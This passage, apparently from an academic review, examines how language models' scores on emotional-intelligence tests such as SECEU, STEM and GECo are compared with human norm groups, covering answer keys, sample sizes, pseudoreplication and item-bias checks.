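Replacing human constructs with ones designed for machines does not guarantee a valid test. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five groups that reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each. Yet the models' descriptions of themselves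 had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch for human tests of sexism, racism and morality. Contreras's test also fell far short of the conventional CFI threshold, with a value of 0.53, which was lower than for Peereboom and colleagues' human sample.

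Other developers judge a machine test by whether models keep their order when the conditions change. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models scenarios about cultural values, varying the topic and the role the model played. It also gave 11 of the models a Russian translation and tried a second setting for the randomness of their answers. The ranking remained stable across all these changes, even when scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. But a human norm depends on the scores themselves. If an emotional-intelligence test behaved like this one, its ranking of models could be trustworthy even though their positions relative to the human average changed with the wording.

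## Who decides the right answers, and which people form the norm

GPT-4's score of 117 on SECEU depends on which people determined the right answers and which people set the average score. The same 541 students did both, so the score measures how closely GPT-4 agreed with the students, compared with how closely they agreed with one another. Most other tests use different people for the two jobs, and either job can be done badly even if the other is done well.

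### Crowds, experts and theories

The original MSCEIT had two answer keys. Under general consensus, an answer's score is the proportion of people in a large sample who chose it. Under expert consensus, the score is the proportion of a panel of emotion researchers who chose it, so an answer chosen by 81% of the experts scores 0.81. Mayer and colleagues had at first argued that general consensus was a good enough standard because emotional expressions and language had evolved. Others objected that it might fail to identify people who are unusually good at understanding emotions.

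Consensus scoring cannot give an answer more credit for being better than the most popular one. Suppose that 60% of a sample reads a forced smile as happiness and 15% correctly sees embarrassment. The correct answer earns 0.15 points and the wrong one earns 0.60. Someone who always picks the most popular answer gets full marks on the whole test. This matters particularly for machines, because a model that understood emotions better than people do would lose points for it.

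Using experts instead of ordinary people to set the right answers made little difference on the MSCEIT. Austin (2010), in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, reports that scores under the expert and general keys correlate at between 0.93 and 0.98. Ordinary people may know as much about emotions as specialists, or the specialists may have answered as ordinary people would. Austin objects to both keys because the right answer is whatever most of the group chose, whereas an intelligence test has answers that someone can derive by logic or check against facts.

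Majority opinion has more authority on some questions than on others. People settle what "frustrated" means by how they use the word, but most people could be wrong about whether a certain reply will calm a colleague, because that is a matter of fact.

Experts can also disagree. *ASSESSING EI*, the supplement that contains the STEM's items, gives each option's average rating from experts and the share of experts who chose it. The experts were unanimous on only 3 of the 44 items. On 11 items, fewer than 60% chose the most popular option. In one item, a junior employee accuses Teo of causing an equipment malfunction. Half the experts chose for Teo to ignore the accusation, and half chose for him to explain that he was not at fault. None chose for him to learn more about the equipment, although that option had the highest average rating.

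The STEU's answer key is based on the psychologist Ira Roseman's theory rather than a vote. The theory derives an emotion from how a person judges the situation. In that theory, relief follows when something unpleasant stops, so relief is the only correct answer to the item about Alfonso's supervisor. Austin considers this approach an improvement but notes that the answers are correct only within that theory. Mayer and colleagues add that not everyone will accept a given theory, and that even good theories fit the evidence imperfectly.

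For the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues tried a combination called veridical scoring. Eight psychologists who had published on emotion received a 12- to 22-page manual for each branch that summarised the relevant research. They first marked every option of 159 items as worth full, partial or no credit, then discussed their disagreements. The test's makers dropped items that had no clear answer. This is the best of these methods, because the experts had to consider evidence and one another's objections. The researchers still made practical compromises, such as withdrawing the experts' partial credit on the video items because those items had turned out to be too easy.

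### What else a consensus score picks up

Many emotional-intelligence tests use rating scales, which can also penalize people for their rating habits. Suppose that 45% of a sample rates the anger in a face as 4 out of 5 and 25% rates it as 3. Someone who sees the same anger but habitually gives cautious ratings will choose 3 and earn 0.25 points instead of 0.45. Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, accept that average ratings from ordinary people and from experts largely agree, but object that the scoring mixes knowledge of emotions with a habit of giving high, low or extreme ratings.

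In *The Scoring Challenge of Emotional Intelligence Ability Tests*, Huyghe, Hovasapian and Fontaine (2022) measured how much such habits matter. They gave 1,184 young people in Belgium, Britain, Germany and Spain six emotional scenarios, each with four possible reactions to rate from very unlikely to very likely. They took the answer key from earlier research in 27 countries on what people infer from emotion words. Half the reactions were likely and half unlikely, so someone who rated everything as likely would gain nothing overall.

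A statistical model in which only emotional understanding explained the ratings fitted badly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) between 0.59 and 0.74 in the four countries. The CFI rose to between 0.88 and 0.96 when the researchers added a general tendency to agree and allowed for people reading a particular scenario in their own way. They could therefore measure emotional understanding, but only after separating it from these other influences, which a consensus score for each answer does not do.

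### How an answer with no opinion could beat GPT-4

Test-takers divide ten points among the emotions in each SECEU item, so they can't rate everything high, but they can choose how evenly to spread the points. Wang and colleagues print two items with their keys. In the model airplane item, the students' averages were 3.56, 3.09, 1.78 and 1.57. In the other, Aunt Li has a malignant tumour despite her careful lifestyle, and there is little chance of a cure. The averages were 3.45 for desperate, 2.04 for fear, 2.17 for helpless and 2.33 for sad.

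A test-taker who gives 2.5 points to every emotion expresses no opinion at all. For Aunt Li, the distance from the key is:

√[(2.5 − 3.45)² + (2.5 − 2.04)² + (2.5 − 2.17)² + (2.5 − 2.33)²] = 1.12

The same answer is 1.69 from the airplane key, so the average distance is 1.40. A test-taker who kept that average over all 40 items would get a standard score of 100 + 15 × (2.79 − 1.40) / 0.822, or about 125. GPT-4 scored 117, and the best of the 541 students also had an average distance of 1.40.

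Other answers to the two items give stranger results:

| How the test-taker spreads the ten points | Airplane distance | Aunt Li distance | Average | Standard score at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 in the key's order | 0.76 | 1.36 | 1.06 | 132 |
| 2.5 to every emotion | 1.69 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 125 |
| 6, 3, 1, 0 in the key's order | 3.01 | 3.53 | 3.27 | 91 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 in the reverse order | 3.89 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 86 |

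The third test-taker ranks the emotions in the same order as the students did but is more decisive, and scores 34 points lower than someone with no opinion. The fourth reverses the order and scores only five points lower than the third.

Two items can only illustrate the risk. The test's key is public, so anyone could repeat the calculation on all 40 items. The even answer would score lower on items where the students' averages were further apart. But to bring its score down to 100, a typical item would need averages about as far apart as 4.9 for one emotion and 1.7 for each of the others.

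A high score on such a test could therefore come from moderate answers as well as from insight, but this does not show that GPT-4 scored well by hedging.

The scoring formula contributes to this problem as much as the crowd does. Huyghe and colleagues describe an alternative that correlates the pattern of someone's answers with the pattern of the key. On the airplane item, the decisive answer of 6, 3, 1 and 0 correlates at 0.96 with the key, and the reversed answer at −0.96. The even answer has no pattern to correlate, so it would get no credit. This method ignores how strong the emotions are and still treats the crowd's view as correct, but it would stop rewarding indecision.

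### How many people, and which ones

A norm based on a sample has a margin of error. If the people were a random sample of the population and their scores followed a bell curve, the margins would be:

| Test | People in the norm group | 95% margin for the average, in standard-score points | People expected above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 112 | ±2.8 | 3 |
| GECo, management | 149 | ±2.4 | 3 |
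| STEU | 200 | ±2.1 | 5 |
| SECEU | 541 | ±1.3 | 12 |
| MSCEIT 2 | 3,000 | ±0.5 | 68 |

A sample of 112 people is enough to estimate the average fairly well, but it is far too small to tell whether a model does better than 97% or 99% of people, because only about three of the 112 would be in the top 3%.

These margins do not cover the larger risk of recruiting unrepresentative people. The 221 adults who took both editions of the MSCEIT came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and 93% of them had at least some college education. They averaged 114 on the MSCEIT 2, with a standard deviation of 11.9. If they had been the norm group, a model that scores 130 on the published scale would have scored 120, and an average North American would have scored 82.

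SECEU's students are also educated and aged 17 to 30. They may understand emotions better than most Chinese adults, or worse because they have less life experience. Nobody can tell without testing a broader sample.

The balance of men and women in a sample can also affect the norm. Among Austin's students, women outscored men on the STEM by 0.59 standard deviations, or about nine standard-score points. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference on SECEU, so its sample being 63% women should not affect the norm much.

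The effects of recruiting people differently can also be mistaken for cultural differences. In the study by Huyghe and colleagues, the Belgians scored higher on emotional understanding than the British, Germans and Spaniards. Psychology students each recruited one Belgian participant, while a commercial survey service recruited participants in the other countries. The researchers think the difference in recruitment explains the gap better than culture or language does.

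Language also made scores harder to compare across countries. The translators checked the German and Spanish versions by translating them back into English and discussing the results. Even so, the researchers could compare the countries' averages only after allowing for 11 of the 24 items being rated higher in some countries than in others by people with the same emotional understanding. In measurement invariance terms, the loadings were equal across countries, but only some of the intercepts were.

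Chinese students set both the answer key and the human norm for SECEU, but the models answered an English translation by two members of the team. Wang and colleagues report no results from English-speaking people. The highest-scoring emotion in the airplane item is "expectant", where an English speaker would more naturally say "hopeful". A model could lose points for taking the English word literally, or gain them by knowing how Chinese students tend to see such situations.

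### Effort, instructions and second chances

People in a norm group do not always try their best. For the MSCEIT 2, 15,046 people logged on, and 6,180 of them were eligible and completed most of the survey. Mayer and colleagues removed 867 for finishing in under 12 minutes, failing an attention check, skipping at least a tenth of the questions, or giving the same response more than half the time. They drew their final 3,000 at random from the rest, to match the census. The rule about repeated responses would also exclude someone who gave 2.5 points to everything on SECEU. Wang and colleagues say their 541 students gave valid responses, but do not explain what made a response valid.

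Excluding careless test-takers usually raises the human average and narrows the spread of scores. For a model that scores above the average, the higher average lowers its standard score while the narrower spread raises it, so the net effect is hard to predict. Researchers therefore need to publish their exclusion rules and, ideally, the results with no one excluded.

The test instructions also matter. Wang and colleagues gave the test as though it had no correct or incorrect answers, but scored students by their distance from a correct answer. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management* points out that the GECo's management subtest asks people what they would do, which measures typical behaviour. On this subtest, as on the regulation subtest, people may therefore be describing their habits while a model picks the answer that seems best.

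Wang and colleagues gave models another advantage by keeping the best result from several prompts. *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* reports a test-retest reliability of 0.85 for the full STEM, which implies that a person's standard score varies by about 5.8 points from one sitting to the next. Keeping the best of four sittings would therefore raise a person's score by about six points on average, without any improvement in ability. GPT-4's score of 117 was not chosen as the best of several results.

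Averaging several runs, as Schlegel and colleagues did, is fairer because it favours neither good nor bad luck, but it also makes a model's score steadier than a person's score from a single attempt. This makes little difference when comparing averages, but it matters when counting how many people a model outperforms.

### When the human average moves

Schlegel and colleagues' study contains two human averages for the same GECo management subtest. They compared the models with the 45% average from the test's original validation. Later, they gave 97 people the original items alongside ChatGPT-4's new ones, and these participants averaged 54% on the original items. The difference is too large to be chance. On a scale with the original mean at 100, the newer participants average 107.5.

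The models averaged 75%, a standard score of 125 relative to the first group and 121 relative to the second. Both scores are far above average, but the choice of norm group changes the models' lead by four points.

Several things could explain the shift. The newer participants averaged 39 years old, compared with 22 for the original group, and were all native English speakers. About half had already practised on ChatGPT-4's version, and the researchers had removed people who rushed or scored extremely low. The source of the original average is also uncertain, since Schlegel and colleagues attribute it to the GECo's second validation study in their methods section and to its first in their results.

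On other tests, the human average differed between samples by varying amounts. People scored 67% on GEMOK-Blends in its validation and 68% in the new study. On the STEU, Williams and Rosman's Sydney students averaged 11 percentage points higher than the original sample, which is 0.85 of that sample's standard deviation, or about 13 standard-score points. Changing the human sample can therefore shift a model's score relative to people by more than the gap between two competing models.

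### Is the STEM's 52% a percentage of right answers?

Schlegel and colleagues marked each of the models' STEM answers as right or wrong, and took the human average of 52% from the original study. That average may be a weighted score instead, since the test's makers had expert weights for every option. Under weighted scoring, an answer earns the share of experts who chose it. The experts were seldom unanimous, so someone who always picked their favourite option would average only 73%. All six models scored between 75% and 83%, so if the 52% is a weighted score, nobody in the human sample could have matched the weakest model.

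The small spread of the human scores on the STEM suggests that answers were not scored simply as right or wrong. The standard deviation was 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the same students on the STEU, which has almost as many items. Austin quotes a reliability of 0.68 for the STEM in its developers' first study. With right-or-wrong scoring, such a small spread and that reliability could occur together only if nearly everyone got the same half or so of the items right and missed the rest.

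Researchers use both scoring rules. *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* used weights to score a short version of the STEM. *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* marked answers to a 20-item German version right or wrong, and people averaged 63%. Schlegel and colleagues' own participants got 69% of the 18-item version right. Both figures are well above 52%, though shorter versions may also be easier.

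A weighted average of 52% would correspond to roughly 60–68% right answers, depending on which wrong options people chose. The models' lead on the STEM would then be 10 to 18 percentage points instead of 26. The human average over the five tests would rise only from 56% to 58% or 59%, so the models would still be clearly ahead. Rescoring the 112 students' answers could settle the question.

### A specification for a human baseline

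Published guidance covers some of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. Developers should also report any important differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point. Burnell and colleagues propose a stricter standard, with identical test conditions for humans and AI and a representative sample of adults.

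Neither addresses answer keys that come from a crowd. For an emotional-intelligence test, a sound baseline would need at least the following:

| Part of the baseline | Specification |
|---|---|
| Answer key | Experts set it from published evidence before the norm group takes the test, and drop items on which they still disagree after discussion. |
| Check on the scoring | The developers publish the scores of random answers, even answers and always choosing the same option. |
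| People | At least 1,000 adults from a named population, with quotas for age, sex and education. |
| Language | People and models take the same version. Each translation has its own norm group. |
| Instructions | Everyone is to give the best answer, not the most typical one. |
| Sittings | Models get one prompt, fixed in advance, and at least ten runs, all of which count. About 200 people take the test twice. |
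| Scoring | The same program scores people and models. |
| Results | The developers report the average, the spread, the percentage of people outscored, and the results before and after exclusions. |

With 1,000 people, the margin of error for the average is about 0.9 points, and around 23 people should score above 130. That is enough to estimate a rough percentile at the top of the scale, but distinguishing the best 1% from the best 0.1% would take many more people. The repeated sittings would show how much a person's score varies by chance, which readers need to know before comparing that score with the average of ten runs.

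Schlegel and colleagues paid their participants about £9 an hour. At that rate, an hour-long test for 1,000 people, with a second sitting for 200 of them, would cost £10,800 before recruitment fees.

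## What a distance from the human mean says about a machine

Even with a good baseline, readers can interpret a score such as GPT-4's 117 on SECEU in three ways. As a rank, it means GPT-4 did better than 89% of the students. As a measure of ability, it means GPT-4 understands emotions as well as a person who scores 117. As a prediction, it means GPT-4 will handle situations as such a person would, for instance by noticing that an angry customer is really embarrassed.

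A claim about where the model ranks among the people tested requires the least evidence. The people and the model must answer the same questions under the same scoring rule, and the researchers must describe the people. The rank holds however the model found its answers, just as a calculator is better than most people at long division however it works.

A model's distance from the human mean can be read as an amount of ability only if equal scores reflect equal understanding in people and models (measurement invariance) and equal steps on the scale reflect equal differences in understanding. Nobody has shown either for SECEU. Fifteen points always correspond to a difference of 0.822 in average distance from the answer key, but going from 85 to 100 might mean no longer mistaking grief for anger, while going from 115 to 130 might mean giving fear two points instead of three. The scale also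 has no zero at which understanding is absent, so a score of 117 does not mean 17% more understanding than a score of 100.

Using a score to predict performance elsewhere requires evidence from outside the test. People who do well on one emotional task often do well on similar ones, but a model's skills can be much more uneven. Lin cites a false-belief task on which GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. Few people who could solve one version would fail the other every time, so the same score supports a stronger prediction about a person than about a model.

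### Why a score of 100 can be below average

Wang and colleagues write that a score of 130 is higher than 97.7% of people's scores. That percentage is correct for a bell curve, but the students' raw scores were skewed, and converting them to standard scores did not remove the skew.

The table compares the percentage of students that each model outscored with the percentage that a bell curve would predict. The last column shows each model's score on a scale based on ranks, a common alternative. For example, a model that outscored 44% of the students would get the score that beats 44% of people on a bell curve.

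| Model | Published score | Students outscored | Bell-curve prediction | Score based on rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 83 | 13% | 13% | 83 |
| ChatGLM | 94 | 28% | 34% | 91 |
| Dolly | 98 | 38% | 45% | 95 |
| Babbage | 100 | 44% | 50% | 98 |
| Curie | 102 | 50% | 55% | 100 |
| Oasst | 107 | 64% | 68% | 105 |
| text-davinci-003 | 114 | 83% | 82% | 114 |
| GPT-4 | 117 | 89% | 87% | 118 |

The median student scored about 102, so a model could score above 100 and still do worse than most of the students. The two kinds of score differ by at most three points here, and some models gained or lost more than that when the prompt changed.

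The shape of the score distribution matters more at the extremes. If the 541 students' scores followed a bell curve, about 12 would be above 130, but the highest was only about 125. A score of 130 on SECEU is therefore higher than every student's score in the norm group, rather than 97.7% of them as a bell curve would predict. The lowest score was about 36, which on a bell curve would occur about once in 100,000 people.

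### Scores that no person reached

An answer sheet identical to the SECEU key would score about 151, and no student scored in the top 26 points of the scale. Models scoring 130 and 145 would both outscore every student, so the norm group could not be used to interpret the 15-point difference between them.

Such scores on this test do not require unusual insight. The key is the students' average answer, so averaging several students' answers brings the result closer to it. The typical error is divided by the square root of the number of students, so the average of nine ordinary students' independent answers would be about 0.93 from the key, compared with 2.79 for one typical student. That distance gives a score of about 134. A language model learns from the writing of a huge number of people, so a score in this range might similarly come from a good sense of the typical answer.

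Other tests reach their limits in different places. The next table converts the results of Schlegel and colleagues to standard scores, using the published human averages and standard deviations:

| Test | Models' lead, in percentage points | Human standard deviation, in percentage points | Models' average as a standard score | Full marks as a standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 26 | 7 | 156 | 203 |
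| STEU | 18 | 13 | 121 | 146 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 18 | 18 | 115 | 128 |
| GECo, regulation | 30 | 11 | 141 | 160 |
| GECo, management | 30 | 18 | 125 | 146 |

The same six models average from 115 to 156, depending on the test. They lead the human average by the same number of percentage points on both GECo subtests, but score 16 points higher on regulation because people's scores varied less on it. The STEM's 156 is especially doubtful, since the published human average may come from a different scoring rule. Even without the STEM, the results range from 115 to 141.

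Some of the variation in a model's scores across tests could reflect real differences in ability, because a model can be better at emotion regulation than at naming blended emotions. But nobody can score above 128 on GEMOK-Blends, so a developer who wants a more impressive score can choose a different test.

### Sixty runs of six models

A standard deviation of 15 points describes how much people differ from one another, whereas a single model's score varies between runs and prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results on the management subtest had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points over ten runs, or about 6 standard-score points. DeepSeek V3's results on that subtest did not vary, to two decimal places. GPT-4's score for understanding emotions ranged from 117 to 128 across its three runs of the Russian MSCEIT.

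Lin recommends measuring three kinds of stability: across repeated runs of the same prompt, across prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and across model settings and versions. The first check is still needed when a model's temperature is set to zero, which minimises the randomness in its choice of words, because hardware rounding or an unannounced update by the company can still change the answers. Repeating a prompt at zero temperature also doesn't test the other two kinds of stability. DeepSeek V3's identical scores therefore show that it was consistent with one set of instructions, and other instructions might have produced a different score.

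Repeated runs of a model are also not separate test-takers, but Schlegel and colleagues counted them that way. They compared 112 people with ten runs of each of six models on the STEM and reported t(170) = 25.5. The 170 is the number of test-takers minus two, which here means 112 people plus 60 runs, minus two. Counting each model once would have given 116. They counted runs the same way for the other four tests.

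Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. In a comparison of several models, Lin recommends treating each model as one case, for instance by averaging its runs. How much information the extra runs add depends on how similar they are:

effective number = total runs / [1 + (runs per model − 1) × share of variation between models]

On the STEU, about 71% of the variation in the models' scores was between models, and the rest was between runs of the same model. The formula therefore gives 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.71), so the 60 runs are equivalent to about eight independent test-takers. Across the five tests, this number ranges from about seven to about twelve.

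Counting runs as test-takers makes the p-values too small. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same true average. With six model averages in place of the 60 runs, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.015 for GEMOK-Blends, instead of less than 0.001. The other four p-values stay below 0.001. This calculation assumes that models differ from one another as much as people do, but they differ much less. A version of the test that allows for this gives very small p-values for all five.

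The six models' lead over the average person is therefore secure. But the p-values cannot support a claim about language models in general, because the researchers chose six well-known products rather than sampling from all models. Lin advises against generalising at all from fewer than five models, and this study has only one more than that minimum.

Pseudoreplication also affects Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Schlegel and colleagues calculated it with a standard deviation pooled from the people and the 60 runs. The runs' scores varied much less than the people's, so pooling lowered the standard deviation and raised d. For the STEU, the published d is 1.54, but using only the people's standard deviation gives 1.38. On the other tests, pooling raised d by 10–14%.

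The inflation would grow with every additional run. If the researchers had run each model 1,000 times and obtained the same averages and spread, d for the STEU would have risen to about 3.3. Measuring distance from the human mean avoids this problem as long as the standard deviation comes only from people.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

If a test measures the same skill in people and models, items that are hard for people should generally be hard for models too. Across Schlegel and colleagues' 105 items, difficulty for people and difficulty for models had a correlation of 0.46, so human difficulty accounts for about 21% of the variation in difficulty for models. The five full tests have 154 items, but the total is 105 with the short versions of the STEM and the STEU, so the human data probably come from participants in the researchers' later studies.

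A correlation of 0.46 is fairly high compared with results from school and professional exams. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four exams whose difficulty for people was known. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was 0.13 on medical licensing questions, about 0.3 on two tests of reading and writing, and 0.39 on SAT mathematics questions. *HUME* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.52, but across 19 language-processing tasks rather than individual test items.

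Correlations were low partly because the exams were easy for the models. At least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, including 70% of those in the hardest third for people. When nearly every model solves an item, the results can't show whether it was slightly easy or extremely easy. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* warns that difficulty estimates also become unreliable when the simulated test-takers vary too little in ability. The 0.46 correlation might therefore understate the overlap between the emotional situations that people and models find difficult.

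Random variation in the models' answers is a less likely explanation. Their agreement coefficient of 0.88 means the pattern of easy and hard items was quite stable across the six models. The noise implied by that coefficient would reduce a perfect correlation only to about 0.94.

The coefficient of 0.88 for agreement among the models could describe either single models or the average of all six. If it describes the average, two individual models would agree at only about 0.55, which is not far above their correlation of 0.46 with people. Comparing 0.88 with 0.46 therefore doesn't establish that models resemble one another about twice as much as they resemble people.

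Even a very high correlation would not show whether models find every item easier than equally perceptive people do. SECEU's comparison of error patterns cannot show this either, because it does not compare people and models of equal ability.

### Comparing people and models with the same total

Psychologists have a more direct check called differential item functioning. They match people from two groups on their total scores and see whether one group still does better on a particular item. If it does, the item depends on something other than the ability that the rest of the test measures.

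Suppose some people and some models each got about 30 of the STEU's 42 items right. On one item, 60% of the people and 90% of the models chose the correct answer. The odds of success are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the people and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the models, so the odds ratio is 9/1.5 = 6. By a common convention, a ratio below 1.5 is negligible and one of 2 or more is large, so this item strongly favours the models. The answer might have been in their training data, or the item's wording might contain a clue that people overlook.

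Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this method to chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. As far as they know, they were the first to do so. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 students had taken and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times.

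On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but the gaps on individual questions were much larger. On a question about conservation of mass, the chatbots scored 98% and the students 48%. On a question that required interpreting a diagram of particles, the chatbots scored 48% and the students 92%. A standard score would have placed the chatbots slightly above the average student, but a different mix of questions could have placed them far above or below.

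To compare test-takers of similar ability, the researchers used a logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × score on the other items + b₂ × group + b₃ × score on the other items × group

The group variable is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If b₂ is above zero and b₃ is zero, the item is easier for chatbots at every level of ability. In the STEU example, b₂ would be the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.79. If b₃ is not zero, the advantage changes with ability and may reverse.

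The regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance-exam items. Zeinfeld and colleagues then repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots, which should have produced almost no flags. It produced none on the entrance exam, but three chemistry items were flagged in more than 10% of the repetitions. These items had very low correlations with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend using only items whose correlation is at least 0.20.

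A simpler method flagged more items, including some in the comparisons between students. It also gave the opposite direction for all 20 items that the regression had flagged. Such complete disagreement looks more like swapped labels than a real conflict. The raw results support the regression, since the simpler method lists the particle diagram as favouring chatbots.

The recommended cut-off would be a problem for four of the five emotional-intelligence tests, because many of their items would be too weakly related to the rest of the test for this check to be dependable. In Schlegel and colleagues' human samples, the average correlation between an item and the rest of its test was 0.12 for the STEU, 0.15 for the management subtest, 0.16 for the STEM and 0.19 for GEMOK-Blends. Only the regulation subtest, at 0.28, was above 0.20.

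### Why strong models are hard to match

The method needs people and models with similar scores. If human scores follow a bell curve, about 29 of the 180 people in the GEMOK-Blends norm group would reach the models' average, as would 17 of the 200 for the STEU and seven of the 149 for the management subtest. The expected number is less than one for the regulation subtest and practically zero for the STEM. Seven people are too few to estimate how often people at that level solve each item. Current models probably score higher, which would leave even fewer people to match them with.

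Zeinfeld and colleagues removed the students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. That makes the comparison fair, but it discards most of the people when the models are very strong. A researcher could instead recruit more high-scoring people or add weaker models. Williams and Rosman's eleven models scored from 15% to 80% on the STEU, so models that score like ordinary people are easy to find. But items that work alike for people and weak models may still work differently for strong ones. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' study, the older and newer chatbots' scores formed two separate clusters, which they acknowledge may make the matching less robust.

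They also treated the 120 runs as "artificial students". If one chatbot misreads a diagram in the same way 20 times, the analysis counts 20 failures, even though all 20 may have the same cause. A convincing study of an emotional-intelligence test would need dozens of models from different developers, with repeated runs grouped by model.

Translation raises the same problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results in English with their results in other languages. For models of the same ability, an average of 48% of items on a school mathematics test and 32% on MMLU were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English. SECEU's students answered in Chinese and the models in English, so an item that favours the models might do so only in translation. Giving the models both versions would show whether translation is the cause.

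Finally, matching on total scores assumes that the totals are fair. If every item favours models equally, their totals rise too, so the method matches them with more able people and flags no items. Differential item functioning analysis can show which items are out of line with the rest, but not whether the whole test favours one group.

### When a human scale is still useful

A scale based on the human mean works well for turning an obscure raw score into a rank. Hardly anyone knows whether an average distance of 1.89 is good, but most people understand "closer to the key than 89% of the students". The scale works best where the norm group has plenty of people, which on SECEU is up to a score of about 120. Above the best human score, "better than all 541 students" is more accurate than a number such as 140.

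The norm group also has to suit the decision. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of teaching notes, quotes the professional standard that norms should come from the people users would ordinarily want to compare their test-takers with. For a company considering a chatbot for its support line, those people are its support staff. A model could outscore most students and still do worse than the employees it would replace.

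Some decisions require a fixed standard rather than a comparison with people. The same notes distinguish norms from such standards, which include the qualifying exams for doctors and airline pilots. A pilot who lands more safely than 89% of students may still be unfit to fly passengers. Similarly, the developer of a crisis chatbot needs to know how often the chatbot misses a sign of danger, which a score of 117 does not measure.

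## What a correlation with an established test can show

Suppose someone carried out Paech's proposed check and found a correlation of 0.85 between models' scores on EQ-Bench and on an established test. Because some models are better than others at nearly everything, a chemistry test and a law test might correlate just as strongly. How much the 0.85 shows therefore depends on what else the two tests correlate with.

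### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way to check this. A researcher measures several qualities, each by several methods, and tabulates the correlation between every pair of measurements. In the invented example below, the qualities are understanding emotions and solving logic problems. Each is measured by a multiple-choice test and a written test marked by a language model.

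| | Emotions, multiple choice | Emotions, written | Logic, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, written | 0.60 | | |
| Logic, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.20 | |
| Logic, written | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The two emotion tests correlate at 0.60 despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence. An emotion test and a logic test in different formats correlate at only 0.20, which is discriminant evidence. That correlation rises to 0.45 when both tests are multiple-choice, which shows the effect of format. If tests of the same ability in different formats correlated at 0.45, and tests of different abilities in the same format at 0.60, the tests would mostly measure skill at a format. A researcher with only the two emotion tests would have a single correlation and could not tell whether the tests mostly measured ability or skill at a format.

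*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapts this method to tests of language models, using results from 53 models. Knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as tests of the same kind correlated with each other. The labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" are therefore of little use for predicting how a test will rank models.

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format had about twice as much weight in predicting a correlation as a shared subject (0.28 against 0.14). When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model marked the test, the weight of format rose to 0.53 and the effect of subject disappeared.

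The researchers also tested whether particular benchmarks deserved their labels by comparing a benchmark's average correlation with tests of the same quality to its average correlation with tests of a different one. For BBQ, a test of social bias scored by accuracy, the average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, passed the same check. Its correlations with other tests of excessive refusal were 0.52 to 0.62 higher than those with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension tests. The method can therefore detect a distinct quality when the data contain one, and someone could run the same check on EQ-Bench.

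Changing the format can also remove a correlation that should exist. Contreras asked 25 models about the same behavioural tendencies using both direct statements and short scenarios with four options. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. These were self-descriptions, which are less stable than answers to an ability test, but the result is a good reason to use more than one format.

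### How strongly established tests correlate in people

The obvious standard for judging a correlation between a machine test and an established test is how strongly established tests correlate with one another in people. Schlegel and colleagues report these correlations for the tests they used on models. Each of their five samples of 90 to 97 people took one main test, a second emotional-intelligence test and a vocabulary test.

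| Main test | Second emotional test | Correlation with second test | Correlation with vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short version | GECo, management | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| STEU, short version | GEMOK-Blends | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| GEMOK-Blends | STEU, short version | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GECo, regulation | STEM, short version | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GECo, management | STEM, short version | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Weighted average | | 0.32 | 0.24 |

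These correlations are low for tests that are supposed to measure closely related skills. Scores on one test account for only about 10% of the variation in scores on another. The correlations average 0.32, compared with 0.24 for vocabulary, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and vocabulary was the better predictor on the regulation subtest.

Tests that psychologists designed for the same purpose correlate at only 0.32 in people, so a correlation of 0.85 across models looks suspicious as well as impressive. Something other than emotional skill probably contributes to the higher figure.

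### Correcting for unreliable scores

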